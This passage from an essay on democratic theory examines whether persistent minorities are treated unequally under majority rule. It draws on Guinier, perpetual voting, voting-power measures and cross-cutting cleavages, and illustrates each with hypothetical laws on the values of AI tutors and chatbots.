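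Guinier therefore wanted to apply turn-taking to lawmaking too. In the 1991 article she borrowed a standard from the political theorist Charles Beitz, that political decisions should satisfy each person's legitimate preferences "an equal proportion of the time". She listed ways to move towards it, including a minority veto on matters vital to the minority, a requirement for more than a simple majority, and rotation in office. Selma, Alabama, had just agreed to something similar for its school board, with five white and five Black voting members and a chair alternating each year between the two groups. Lewyn describes another of her ideas, cumulative voting among legislators, who could cast extra votes on the issues they cared about most.

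In 1991 she proposed these devices as remedies for groups that the Voting Rights Act protects, not as general principles of democracy. They were meant for places where a hostile and permanent majority rules and the minority gets nothing on the issues it cares about most. The legislature in the AI tutor example isn't hostile, so her remedies would not apply there unless they were extended beyond what she proposed. Her underlying complaint is broader, because, as Lewyn points out, she also thought that majority rule may be unfair whenever "any significant group of people" loses permanently.

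### Race, faction and stalemate

In a New Republic review of Guinier's book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that she never clearly defined a permanent loser. Smokers, optometrists and Volvo drivers rarely elect one of their own, and this worries nobody, because candidates compete for their votes. Everyone also belongs to many groups. Sunstein thought Guinier had to explain when the ordinary chance to join a coalition is not enough.

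Phillips County partly shows why a minority may not get its turn at winning, since white voters there faced social punishment for joining a coalition with it. The religious community's position is less clear. Its members are also farmers, commuters and taxpayers, and they might trade their votes on a road bill for help with AI tutors, but only if some bill is close enough for a twelfth of the votes to matter and other legislators are willing to bargain over what children learn about God.

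Other critics accused Guinier of dividing people by race. She replied that cumulative voting does the opposite of race-conscious districting, in which officials draw boundaries to give a minority group a local majority. Guinier wrote in *Tests of Political Fairness* that voters in effect "redistrict" themselves at every election and can group themselves by race, party, sex or anything else. Chilton County's Republicans are an example. Her reply is weaker for the minority veto, because someone has to decide who holds the veto and over what. Sunstein doubted that anyone could say which issues are of special concern to a minority, or what its interest in them is, when Black Americans themselves disagree about welfare reform. Those questions are even harder to answer for laws on AI values. A clause forbidding chatbots to flatter children or express personal opinions doesn't mention religion,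 so religious parents who held a veto might not realise they needed to use it.

Critics also feared that if small groups could win seats, parties would multiply, extremists would get a platform, and nobody could assemble a majority. Guinier set out these objections herself in 1991, including the point that a rule that blocks laws hostile to a minority can also block laws that would help it. She answered that the illegitimacy of a permanent majority built on prejudice mattered more to her than efficiency and stability. She also argued that letting voters define their own interests might sharpen conflict over issues but would reduce alienation. The reviewer in Boston Review was not persuaded, arguing that readers of Guinier's book were most troubled by the failure of national policy on unemployment and crime in Black communities, and that a national government facing more obstacles would find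 it harder to address either.

When a veto blocks a law on AI values, the choice stays with whoever had it before, usually the developer. A veto therefore protects people who want the state to leave something alone, such as the religious parents, since a religious publisher could then sell them an AI tutor that affirms their faith. It wouldn't help a minority that wanted a new restriction, such as a ban on chatbots giving advice about abortion.

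Briffault thought Guinier's proposals for elections were fairly moderate, since most democracies already use some form of proportional representation. He had more doubts about her proposals to change the rules inside legislatures. Guinier presented those changes as reforms of procedure, but he thought they were really about results and that carrying them out would risk heavy outside interference. Guinier conceded some of this in her 1991 article, where she called the legislative remedies "much more problematic" than the electoral ones. In her 1994 talk, she said that cumulative voting and supermajority rules "are not the answer" but a way to start a debate.

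### Giving past losers more weight

Guinier left it to judges and negotiators to decide when a minority's turn had come. Computer scientists have since written rules that decide it automatically. In 2020 Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, in which the same people make a series of decisions and the voting rule takes account of who lost the earlier ones. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) illustrates it with a group of friends who choose an outing each week. Nobody knows what the friends will want in future weeks, so the rule can use only this week's votes and the record of past ones.

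Some voting rules weight each person's vote by how often that person has lost, and the option with the most total weight wins. Suppose 100 people face ten AI value questions, and 60 always want one answer while 40 always want the other. Under simple majority rule, the 60 win all ten. Now suppose every vote starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 each time its owner loses, with ties going to the larger group.

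| Question | Weight of the 60 | Weight of the 40 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Majority |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | Minority |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | Majority |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | Majority (tie) |
| 5 | 120 | 160 | Minority |
| 6 | 180 | 160 | Majority |
| 7 | 180 | 200 | Minority |
| 8 | 240 | 200 | Majority |
| 9 | 240 | 240 | Majority (tie) |
| 10 | 240 | 280 | Minority |

A majority with 60% of the voters wins six of ten decisions, and a minority with 40% wins four. Lackner called this property simple proportionality. It requires every option to win in proportion to its support when people's preferences never change and each person approves one option. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, connected it to the older problem of dividing seats in a parliament, with decisions in place of seats. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023)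 states more generally that a group with a given percentage of the voters should control the same percentage of the decisions.

Taking turns can mean an equal split of wins as well as a six-to-four one. Beitz's standard, taken literally, would satisfy everyone equally often, so two fixed blocs would win five times each. Guinier's son also gave each side one game, although twice as many children wanted tag. Yet Guinier usually described a majority that still rules but no longer gets everything, which is closer to six and four. So even people who favour turns disagree on the pure proceduralists' question of what share of wins would be fair.

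Small groups also wait a long time. Under the same rule, the religious community would lose the first ten questions, tie on the eleventh, and not be sure of a win until the twelfth. A lottery would give it a better than even chance of at least one win in the first ten. Lackner also studied "dry spells", the number of times in a row a person can lose. A guaranteed limit on these might matter more to the parents than a proportional share over a century of lawmaking.

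His work includes a safeguard that would be useful for AI laws, called the independence of uncontroversial decisions. Under this condition, a decision that satisfies everyone should not affect other decisions. Almost nobody wants chatbots to encourage children to kill themselves, so banning this should not use up the religious community's turn. The weights in the table meet the condition because they change only when someone loses.

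These rules assume honest voters and a fair agenda, and a legislature may have neither. A group that expects its opponents to win the next vote anyway could pretend to care about the question to build up weight. The majority could put trivial questions on the ballot just before the minority's turn. The standard model also assumes a fixed set of voters who all take part, but in practice people miss votes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software that learns absent voters' preferences and votes for them. Using it here would mean relying on an AI system's judgement of what people value to decide what AI systems should value.

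### Can people share out AI values in turns?

The six-to-four count weights every question equally. The minority's four wins might cover the tutor's spelling, default voice, lesson length and homework advice, while the majority decides what it teaches about God, sex, abortion and death. Letting people put more votes on the questions they care about most, as Guinier suggested for legislators, would help. Suppose each of the 100 people has ten votes to distribute over the ten questions. If the 60 spread theirs evenly, each question gets 60 of their votes, and the 40 can outvote them on the four questions they care about most by putting 100 votes on each.

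Cumulative voting works well when the two sides care about different things. If both care most about religion, the 60 can put all 600 of their votes there and beat the minority's 400. The result also depends on guesswork. A minority that correctly expected the majority to spread its votes evenly could put about 66 votes on each of six questions and win six of the ten. Sunstein also warned that cumulative voting inside a legislature could give too much power to small groups with intense interests, such as tobacco companies and the gun lobby. AI developers would clearly be another such group, because few people care as much as they do about the wording of a chatbot law.

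Some answers should not depend on whose turn it is. A majority is not entitled to a tutor that occasionally mocks a child's faith, nor is a minority entitled to a chatbot that hides from an abused fifteen-year-old how to report the abuse. Mark Graber (1996) made a related point about Guinier's use of Madison. He argued that Madison's institutions were supposed to minimise the influence of any prejudice on policy, not to represent all prejudices equally. Guinier partly allowed for this. The standard she quotes from Beitz covers only legitimate preferences, and she noted that constitutional courts could strike down laws that served illegitimate ones.

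Groups should take turns winning ordinary disagreements, but not disagreements about rights. People who disagree about AI values often also disagree about which questions are ordinary. Many voters think a teenager has a right to accurate information about contraception, while some religious parents think they have a right to decide when she hears it. If the majority classifies the questions, it can treat the ones it cares about most as matters of right and let the minority take turns only on the rest.

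A model also has to make sense as a whole. The 2023 paper on proportional rules assumes a sequence of independent decisions, but a developer typically writes one specification and trains one model on it. Suppose the parents win the question about religion and the majority wins the one about abortion. The tutor would teach that scripture is true but, when the child asks about abortion, present scripture's teaching as one view among several. The parents and everyone else might prefer a tutor that was neutral throughout. If the question about religion were decided again every year, the tutor could teach a child that scripture is true one year and be neutral about it the next.

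Guinier called this the "checkerboard" problem and pointed to a partial solution by the political scientist Arend Lijphart, in which groups bargain over several issues together. The parents might accept neutral answers on every subject if the tutor waited until children were older to raise sex and the parents had a say in which texts it used to explain their faith. A developer could write a consistent specification from that bargain. The majority would still need a reason to bargain, and a rule that gives the parents a turn could provide one even if the parents never took their turn.

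Taking turns is easier when there are many separate decisions. The 2023 paper mentions experimental systems that predict how people would vote and use those predictions to allocate donated food or match kidney donors with patients. Such a system could follow one group's priorities in six cases out of ten and another's in the other four without contradicting itself in any single case. However, a patient who was denied a kidney because it was the other group's turn would have reason to object.

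## Does a permanent minority have less power, or only worse luck?

Turn-taking gives the losing side more than equal votes would, and a member of the majority may ask why the losers are entitled to that. The losers could answer that they had less power than other citizens from the start, even with equal votes. Permanent defeat would then itself breach political equality. But if they have as much power as anyone else and are merely unlucky in who their fellow citizens are, their complaint must rest on something other than power, such as the damage to their interests that Christiano describes.

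The political theorist Brian Barry insisted on distinguishing power from luck. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, quotes Barry's contrast between people "who do well by exercising power" and "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". A member of a permanent majority seems to be a passive beneficiary, since she would get her way just as reliably if she did not vote.

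*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) considers an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters that votes repeatedly on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes, every Black voter votes no, and nobody expects this to change. The white voters as a group clearly have more power, since they could settle any vote either way. It is much harder to say whether one Black voter has less power than one white voter. Everyone in this debate agrees that Black voters have a serious objection, but they disagree about what it is.

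### Counting decisive votes

A vote is decisive if switching it alone would change the result. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose introduced in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which a given voter's vote is decisive. Abizadeh illustrates it in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* with a council in which three parties control 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes. The largest party is decisive in all eight combinations and scores 1. The other two score 0, although one has three times as many votes as the other.

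Five people with one vote each can vote yes or no in 32 combinations. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 12 of them, so everyone scores 3/8. The scores are equal because majority rule treats all ballots alike and the measure gives every combination the same weight. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) explain in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* that equal weighting amounts to assuming each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. Theorists call this score "a priori" power because it depends only on the voting rule.

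Douglas Rae's argument for majority rule rests on the same assumptions. In it, each of five voters gets her way in 11 of 16 cases. In six of those 11, the other four voters are tied and her vote decides the outcome. In the remaining five, at least three of the other four already agree with her, so her side would have won without her, and Barry would call her success in those cases luck.

This measure can't detect a persistent minority, because it ignores how people vote. One could instead weight each combination of votes by how likely it is, which gives "a posteriori" power. This can reveal a persistent minority in a small body with a narrow majority. If the same three of five people always outvote the other two, each of the three is always decisive, because a single defection would change the result, and the other two never are. But in Ingham and Kolodny's electorate, the white majority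 has 500,000 votes to spare, so no single vote is ever decisive and everyone's a posteriori power is zero.

### Strength in numbers

Abizadeh thinks counting decisive votes misses much of the power people have. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each helps to cause the death, even though one shot would have been enough. Similarly, when three people all vote yes under majority rule, each contributes to the result even though no single vote is decisive.

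Abizadeh and Vetta therefore give partial credit. They take the 3-0 vote and switch one person at a time, which produces three 2-1 votes. Each voter is decisive in two of these, so her vote in the 3-0 result scores 2/3. For larger majorities, they repeat the procedure until they reach a bare majority. A losing vote scores zero, and when everyone has one vote, a winning vote scores the size of a bare majority divided by the number of people on the winning side.

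In two articles from 2021, Abizadeh argued that having numbers on one's side is itself a form of power. Suppose that on most issues, whenever a certain voter supports an option, a majority would support it too. Abizadeh thinks this voter has more power than someone whose views have no such connection to other people's, even though the voter controls nobody. Members of a permanent minority (his examples are Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians) have equal votes but less of this power. Abizadeh concludes that equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism, which lets a national minority govern a region where it is the majority.

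Abizadeh also argued that majoritarians cannot consistently appeal to equality once they accept a system in which voters elect representatives, who then vote on their behalf. In such a system, the arrangement that gives voters the most total power often gives them unequal power. A blog post, *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), replied that this conflict comes from dividing voters into districts, which federalism also does, and that a single national electorate would avoid it. The post added that creating a French-speaking region would make its English speakers a new minority.

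### Praying for rain

Ingham and Kolodny accept partial credit for the sake of argument and apply it to their electorate. A white voter who votes yes is one of 2,000,001 people on the winning side, and his vote scores about 0.75. A Black voter who voted yes would be one of 2,000,002, and her score would differ from his by less than one in a million. Either of them would score zero by voting no. So if power depends on what a person could achieve by voting one way or the other, the two have practically the same amount.

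This calculation assumes that if one person voted differently, everyone else would still vote as before. Abizadeh's argument works only if that assumption is false. If a white voter who voted no would lead the other white voters to vote no too, he would win whichever way he voted, whereas a Black voter would always lose.

This doesn't follow just because all white voters are certain to vote alike. Two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but if one kept quiet about a scandal, the other could still report it. The explanation also can't be that white voters influence each other, because Abizadeh's claim is supposed to hold even without such influence, for instance if everyone votes secretly and at the same time.

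One could still argue that white voters vote alike because the racial hierarchy shapes all their preferences. On this reasoning, if one of them had voted no, it would have been because the hierarchy had pushed them all towards no. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it changes the past to explain why the person acted differently.

Ingham and Kolodny reject backtracking as a way to measure power. They imagine a man, Jones, who reads the weather forecast at breakfast and prays for rain on exactly the mornings when it predicts rain. It usually rains after he prays and rarely when he doesn't. With backtracking, Jones can make it rain, because if he had prayed on a dry day, the forecast would have predicted rain and rain would probably have followed. Without backtracking, the weather would be the same whether or not he prayed, so he has no power over it. In another of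 their cases, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union. With backtracking, each worker has the power, together with the others, to get the union approved, because if she had voted for it, the boss would never have made the threat. Ingham and Kolodny think it would be a cruel joke for the boss to claim this.

Abizadeh's argument might fail even if we allow backtracking. A white voter might turn against white supremacy after long talks with a colleague, while no other white voter changed their mind. He would then be outvoted, just as a Black voter is. And Black voters' objection to their position doesn't seem to depend on whether this story or the one about the hierarchy is more plausible.

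Abizadeh's defenders might reply that a measure of power should not depend on the circumstances of one vote. Ingham and Kolodny agree, but they would measure a person's power in each possible situation, without backtracking, and then take the average. Since having more people on one's side adds no power in any single situation, it adds none to the average.

### Five voters

So far, everyone's vote has been certain. Ingham and Kolodny also construct a case with some uncertainty, in which a member of the minority counts as more powerful than a member of the majority.

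Voter 1 belongs to a minority and voters 2 to 5 belong to a majority. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with voters 4 and 5, but with probability p they side with voter 1, for example because someone has framed the issue in non-racial terms. Since p is less than one half, voter 1 usually loses. Suppose she supports a measure and p is 0.2, so she loses four times in five. A vote for the winning side scores 1 if three people vote that way, 3/4 if four do and 3/5 if all five do.

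| | Expected score of voting for | Expected score of voting against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If voter 1 votes for the measure, she wins only when voters 2 and 3 join her. Her vote is then decisive, so her expected score is 0.2. If she votes against it, her vote is decisive 20 percent of the time and the result is unanimous the other 80 percent, so her expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Voter 5 is never decisive. When he wins, he is one of four voters on the winning side. This happens 20 percent of the time if he votes for the measure and 80 percent if he votes against it, so his expected scores are 0.15 and 0.60. Voter 1 scores higher than voter 5 whichever way they vote, as she does whenever p exceeds 3/23, or about 0.13.

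The arithmetic is right, but voter 1 gets her 0.68 by voting against her own view. In practice she will vote for the measure and score 0.20, while voter 5 will vote against it and score 0.60. Ingham and Kolodny can fairly reply that power is what a person could do, and that looking only at what people will do measures success instead. Still, a religious parent who always loses on AI tutors would take little comfort in hearing that she could help pass the neutral-tutor law by voting for it. Equal voting power may not be worth much to her if that ability is what it gives her.

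### Do libertarians and Bolsheviks deserve compensation?

If losing every vote meant having less power, anyone with sufficiently unpopular opinions could demand extra power in the name of equality. Abizadeh considers this absurd, so he counts only structural minorities as having less power. Their members vote alike because they share a social position based on, for example, language, ethnicity, race, class or geography. He says that persistently outnumbered libertarians or Bolsheviks have no claim to special procedures.

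He also gives a technical reason for this restriction. Measuring a person's power requires asking what would happen if she had different preferences. If her preferences are what put her in the minority, changing them takes her out of it, and the calculation no longer includes her disadvantage. A minority defined by language avoids this problem, because a French speaker who changes her mind about a law still speaks French.

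Ingham and Kolodny answer that we can first identify the people in a group and then imagine them with other opinions. We can ask what would happen if every student in a class had scored above a B, even if B was in fact the median grade. Similarly, we can identify the actual Bolsheviks and ask what would happen if one of them voted differently.

Backtracking then works for Bolsheviks too. Suppose 1,000,000 people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders recommend and 2,000,001 always vote the opposite way. If one follower had voted no instead of yes, it would have been because the leaders had recommended no. The majority would then have voted yes, and the follower would still have lost. If Abizadeh allows backtracking for racial minorities, he needs a reason to forbid it for Bolsheviks, and Ingham and Kolodny see none.

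They add that the majority doesn't have to last. Suppose a singer's fans form a majority for one day and will vote on a proposed holiday in the singer's honour however the singer decides. By Abizadeh's reasoning, each fan has more power than each non-fan that day, though nobody would call the non-fans a persistent minority.

### French speakers and people who worry about machines

Laws on AI values could create both types of minority. Suppose a mostly English-speaking country requires public AI tutors to teach in English, although its French speakers repeatedly object. It also requires chatbots to deny having feelings. A small group thinks this is wrong, because AI systems might have feelings, and it too loses every vote. On Abizadeh's account, the French speakers have less power than other citizens, and equality may require letting a French-speaking province set its own rules for tutors.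 The same account treats those who object to the chatbot rule simply as eccentrics.

Most people would probably agree that the French speakers have the better claim, but voting power doesn't explain it well. A French-speaking mother might decide on her own that English lessons would help her children find work, and a member of the other group might read a persuasive book and change his mind. Both would then be on the winning side. He would have nothing left to complain about, but her children would still have to learn from a tutor in their second language, however she voted. The difference is in what the law does to people, and Christiano's theory can account for it without claiming that the mother had a weaker vote.

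The religious community that wants believing AI tutors falls between these groups. Most members are born into it, and it shapes their schools and marriages, so it resembles a language community. But they vote alike on tutors because of what they believe, and people can stop believing. Abizadeh's examples of social positions don't include religion, though he doesn't present them as a complete list. If religion counts, he has to explain why growing up among believers gives people a claim that growing up among Bolsheviks doesn't.

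### Replies since 2023

Abizadeh's 2025 article doesn't discuss this critique, though he thanks Ingham and Kolodny for comments on earlier drafts. He defends the idea that people can have power without doing anything. In one of his examples, a government keeps taxes low because it fears that hundreds of business owners would leave. Another small business owner, who cannot move away, has no effect on the government, but Abizadeh thinks he has power because the outcome varies with what he wants. If owners came to need better-educated workers, they would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. By contrast, someone who benefits from an old and reliable water system is just lucky, because he would still get water if he preferred kombucha.

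The example doesn't remove the difficulty, because the immobile owner's wishes change along with everyone else's. If he alone came to want higher taxes, perhaps for moral reasons, they would stay low. So Abizadeh still seems to need a reason to imagine the whole group changing its mind at once. He also suspects that members of a majority don't deserve resentment if their power comes only from sharing others' preferences, although it may be fair to ask them to help prevent the harm.

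Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, objects to Abizadeh's remedy. He argues that frequent referendums decided by simple majority can solve the problem under certain conditions. Because everyone has several identities, no group will lose every referendum. In a purely representative system, by contrast, voters only choose politicians every few years. Referendums might help the French speakers on taxes or transport, but would help them less on AI tutors, where language divides the voters.

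### Does political equality require equal power?

Even if Abizadeh is right that permanent minorities have less power, that violates equality only if equality requires people to have equal power of this kind. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that it does. Swing voters have more a posteriori power than loyal party voters, and hardly anyone considers that undemocratic. Equalising this power would also require redesigning institutions whenever voting patterns changed.

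If equality required equal power of this kind, a person could upset it by thinking for himself, and so would have a reason not to. Suppose three people always vote together, and then one of them begins to make up his own mind. By Abizadeh and Vetta's scoring, the expected score of his vote falls to 1/3, while the other two's votes now average 5/6. (Ingham and Kolodny give 1/6 and 2/3, because they score a unanimous vote of three at 1/3, but the ranking is the same.)

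Other theorists would change what equality demands. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, points out that elected officials have far more power than ordinary citizens. He argues that equality requires only equal arbitrary power, meaning power to influence decisions according to one's own idiosyncratic preferences. On that view, a minority veto over AI tutors would be objectionable if its holders could use it on a whim. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having enough of a say*, argue that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not it is equal. The outvoted would then have to show that they have too little say, but would not need to compare it with anyone else's.

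In 2023, *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* proposed a pluralist account that combines equal status with equal power and gives priority to equal status. The article defines permanent minorities as groups that cannot join coalitions without giving up political views central to their identity. It accepts the common view that their members have as much power as anyone else but get less value from it. They may therefore need more than an equal share of power to have equal status, possibly permanently, and even without past injustice to repair.

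But equal power also matters apart from status. People use political influence to pursue their own aims, including a good education for their children. Since everyone's life matters equally, everyone has a claim to a fair share of that influence, and usually an equal one. Giving a minority extra power leaves others with less than an equal share, which counts against it even when it is justified.

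This account does not depend on showing that permanent losers have weaker votes, but it gives little argument for its claim that they lack equal status unless they are given extra power. Pure proceduralists would deny that claim. Its definition also includes the eccentrics again, since a committed Bolshevik's politics may be as central to his identity as a believer's faith is to hers.

The account is more useful for choosing between remedies, because it allows unequal power only when nothing else can secure equal status. If a guaranteed exemption for religious AI tutors would let the parents live as equals, the legislature should prefer it to a veto or extra votes. If only a veto would achieve this, the parents should have one, although other parents, who also care what tutors teach their children, would then have less than a fair share of power.

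## When do the same people lose on every AI question?

A legislature needs to consider exemptions or vetoes only if some group keeps losing, and that depends on how a society's disagreements overlap. Suppose voters decide whether AI tutors may endorse a religion, whether chatbots may advise teenagers about contraception, and whether chatbots must deny having feelings. If the same people are in the minority each time, they lose all three votes, but if each question has a different minority, most people win some votes and lose others.

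Political scientists call a lasting social division, such as one between religions or classes, a cleavage. Reinforcing cleavages divide people the same way on every issue, for example when the devout are also the poor and the rural. With cross-cutting cleavages, people who disagree on one issue may be allies on another, so a devout factory worker might vote with her church on schools and with her secular colleagues on wages.

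### Madison's many sects

James Madison made an early version of this argument in *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group, whether majority or minority, whose shared passion or interest is "adverse to the rights of other citizens". Voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls, but elections don't stop a majority one. Madison thought nobody could remove the causes of faction, because free people with different property, religions and abilities will always disagree. His solution was to "extend the sphere". A large republic contains more interests and sects, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. Even if it does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

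In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison thought a ruler independent of the majority, such as a hereditary monarch, was poor protection for minorities, since the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a society with so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority would rarely form, and he expected religious freedom to depend on "the multiplicity of sects".

By Madison's reasoning, a state is more likely than the whole country to have one dominant group. If Congress leaves AI values to the states, the same people may therefore lose more often.

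Having many sects would help the strict religious community on some AI questions but not others. If the state is choosing one AI tutor for all public schools, each sect has a reason to vote for a neutral one, because it fears that another sect's faith would win otherwise, so religious variety makes the community's defeat more certain. But if the question is whether families may buy tutors that teach their own faith, several sects might ally to allow it.

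Later writers paid more attention to how divisions become permanent. In a 1967 essay, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the political scientist Stein Rokkan traced Western Europe's parties to four old conflicts: between central governments and outlying regions, state and church, farming and industry, and employers and workers. They argued that the party systems of the 1960s still largely reflected the divisions of the 1920s. If parties last that long, people may divide over a new subject such as AI along existing party lines.

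### Three questions, each split 60 to 40

Suppose voters split 60 to 40 on each of the three AI questions. The table shows the share of people who lose zero, one, two or three votes, first if the same 40 percent are in the minority every time, and then if a person's view on one question is unrelated to their views on the others.

| Votes lost | Same minority each time | Unrelated views |
| --- | --- | --- |
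| None | 60% | 21.6% |
| One | 0% | 43.2% |
| Two | 0% | 28.8% |
| All three | 40% | 6.4% |
| Average number lost | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If people's views on the three questions are unrelated, the chance of losing all three votes is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. The average number of losses is the same in both columns because every vote leaves 40 percent of people on the losing side. In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), the political scientist Nicholas Miller showed that the average generally depends only on how large the majorities are, while losses are spread more unequally as the divisions coincide.

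The difference grows with the number of questions. If people's views on ten questions were unrelated, about one person in 10,000 would lose every time, and about 1.2 percent would lose at least eight. If every question divided people the same way, 40 percent would still lose all ten.

Miller calls people who lose on every issue "universal losers", and points out that on yes-or-no questions they must all hold the same views, because anyone who disagreed with them would have won that vote. So the strict religious parents and the people who think AI systems might have feelings can both lose every yes-or-no vote only if they agree on every question. But many real disputes have more than two sides. If the options are a Catholic tutor, a Muslim tutor and a neutral one, and the neutral one wins, both religious groups lose even though they disagree with each other.

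### Measuring the overlap

Most societies fall somewhere between the two columns. In 1970, Douglas Rae, whose argument for majority rule assumed unrelated views, and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how much two divisions cut across each other. It is the share of all possible pairs of people who are on the same side of one division but on opposite sides of the other. The score is zero when the two divisions coincide, and about one half when they are nearly even and unrelated.

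This measure can't reliably identify persistent minorities because, as Miller notes, it doesn't distinguish overlap that concentrates losses on the same people from overlap that spreads them out. For example, two societies might each vote on two questions, with every vote splitting 60 to 40.

| | First society | Second society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win both votes | 20% | 50% |
| Win only one vote | 80% | 20% |
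| Lose both votes | 0% | 30% |
| Rae and Taylor's score | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In both societies, the people who win only one vote divide equally between the two questions. The scores are identical, although nobody loses twice in the first society and nearly a third of people do in the second. Miller instead takes the share who lose both votes and subtracts the share expected if the two questions were unrelated, which is 16 percent here. The result is −0.16 for the first society and 0.14 for the second. Anyone looking for repeat losers on AI questions would need a measure like Miller's.

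### A majority can lose most of the time

People can also lose often without belonging to a minority that always loses. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe showed in 1976 that a majority of voters can be on the losing side of most votes. In the example below, five people vote on three proposed bans.

| Voter | Ban tutors from endorsing a religion | Ban chatbots from claiming feelings | Ban contraception advice to teenagers | Votes lost |
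| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | For | Against | Against | 2 |
| B | Against | For | Against | 2 |
| C | Against | Against | For | 2 |
| D | For | For | For | 0 |
| E | For | For | For | 0 |

Each ban passes by three votes to two, yet A, B and C, who make up 60 percent of the voters, each lose on two of the three bans. The average number of losses per voter is again 1.2.

Voters A, B and C have reason to be dissatisfied, but they aren't a persistent minority. Each wins sometimes, and they disagree with one another on every ban, so no single exemption would suit them all. They could do better by insisting on a single vote on the whole package. If each gives the three bans equal weight, all three would reject the package, and it would fail three to two.

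The mathematician Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote. In the paradox, more than half the voters lose more than half the time, so more than a quarter of all votes cast are on the losing side. The paradox could therefore arise if the public were narrowly divided on a series of AI questions, but not if nearly everyone agreed on them, as people do about chatbots that encourage suicide.

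### Several questions in one law

Legislators often settle many AI value questions at once. New York's law on chatbots and minors, for example, restricts twelve kinds of features. A developer's specification may cover far more questions, from religious neutrality to sexual content. Combining questions can save a minority from defeat or make its defeat worse.

A legislature with three parties of equal size can illustrate Miller's account of how a minority might benefit. Suppose a religious party wants to allow tutors that teach from within a faith, and a regional party wants public tutors to be available in its language. Each opposes the other's proposal but cares more about passing its own, and the third party opposes both. In separate votes, each proposal loses two to one. If the religious and regional parties put both proposals in one bill, it passes two to one. Miller calls such an alliance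 a "coalition of minorities", a term from the economist Anthony Downs.

The alliance is fragile. The third party could propose deleting the permission for religious tutors, and the regional party would agree. The third party could then join the religious party to repeal the language requirement. With neither measure in force, the religious and regional parties would again prefer their joint bill. Voting theorists call this a cycle, because some majority would always vote to replace whatever is in force.

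In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Miller argued that cycles, which many theorists treated as a defect of majority rule, may help keep a democracy stable. Theorists of pluralism, who study politics as competition among many groups, had credited cross-cutting divisions with making democracies stable, and Miller observed that essentially the same patterns produce cycles. If no majority is secure, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part, because they may be able to break up the winning coalition. This is a more practical hope than waiting for the majority to become kinder, but studies of trust would have to show whether real losers respond to it.

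Minorities cannot form a majority coalition when the same voters hold the majority view on both questions. If those voters are 60 percent of the total, everyone else makes up only 40 percent. A coalition is difficult even when views on the two questions are unrelated. If each question splits voters 60 to 40, 36 percent win on both, 16 percent lose on both and 48 percent win on one. To pass the two minority positions together, the 16 percent need more than 34 points of support from the 48 percent, so about 71 percent of the people with one win would have to care more about the question they lost. That could happen if religion and language matter deeply to the groups concerned and little to everyone else.

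Bundling can also work against a minority. A legislator who disliked New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions could vote against it only by rejecting the whole bill, including its ban on promoting suicide to children. Few politicians would want to defend that vote. Bundling also makes it harder to see who lost, because a legislator who reluctantly accepted the opinion clause is recorded as a supporter, and parents who objected only to that clause appear to have lost on child safety.

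Political parties bundle questions over a much longer period. The political scientist Lee Drutman (2021) contrasts two views of how long majorities should last. Defenders of stable majorities think such majorities let voters judge a government by a clear record. Critics think stable majorities reduce a complex society to "simple winners and losers", and want as many groups as possible to share in governing.

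The US parties used to mix social groups more than they do now. According to *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty*, an article in the California Law Review, southerners and Protestants were the only major demographic groups in the 1950s whose representation within the two parties differed by more than ten percentage points. By contrast, Donald Trump won 58 percent of white voters and 8 percent of Black voters in 2016, according to Protect Democracy's *How did we get here*. If each party also adopts a full set of positions on AI, covering race, sex and religion, the same people could lose on all of them in a single election.

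### Who loses in American votes?

The political scientist Zoltan Hajnal has studied how often Americans vote for losing candidates and how often they lose on ballot measures. His studies don't concern AI, but they are some of the best evidence on whether the same groups keep losing.

*Who Loses in American Democracy?* (Hajnal, 2009) used national exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters in each demographic group had backed a losing candidate. It also identified "superlosers", people whose candidates for president, Congress and governor all lost in the same year. According to Good Authority's summary of the study, *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009), 41 percent of Black voters were superlosers, compared with 14 percent of Asian Americans, 9 percent of whites and 4 percent of Latinos. Only 24 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of liberals were superlosers.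 Black voters still lost much more often than others after Hajnal controlled for party, ideology and other characteristics.

Hajnal attributed this to winner-take-all elections, the unity of Black voters and the sharp divide between them and white voters. Black voters did best in elections to the House of Representatives, where many districts had boundaries that gave them a better chance of electing their candidates. Hajnal thought these elections offered lessons for including minorities elsewhere. Good Authority notes that the study doesn't measure what voters wanted from policy. This matters because people can lose an election and still get laws they like.

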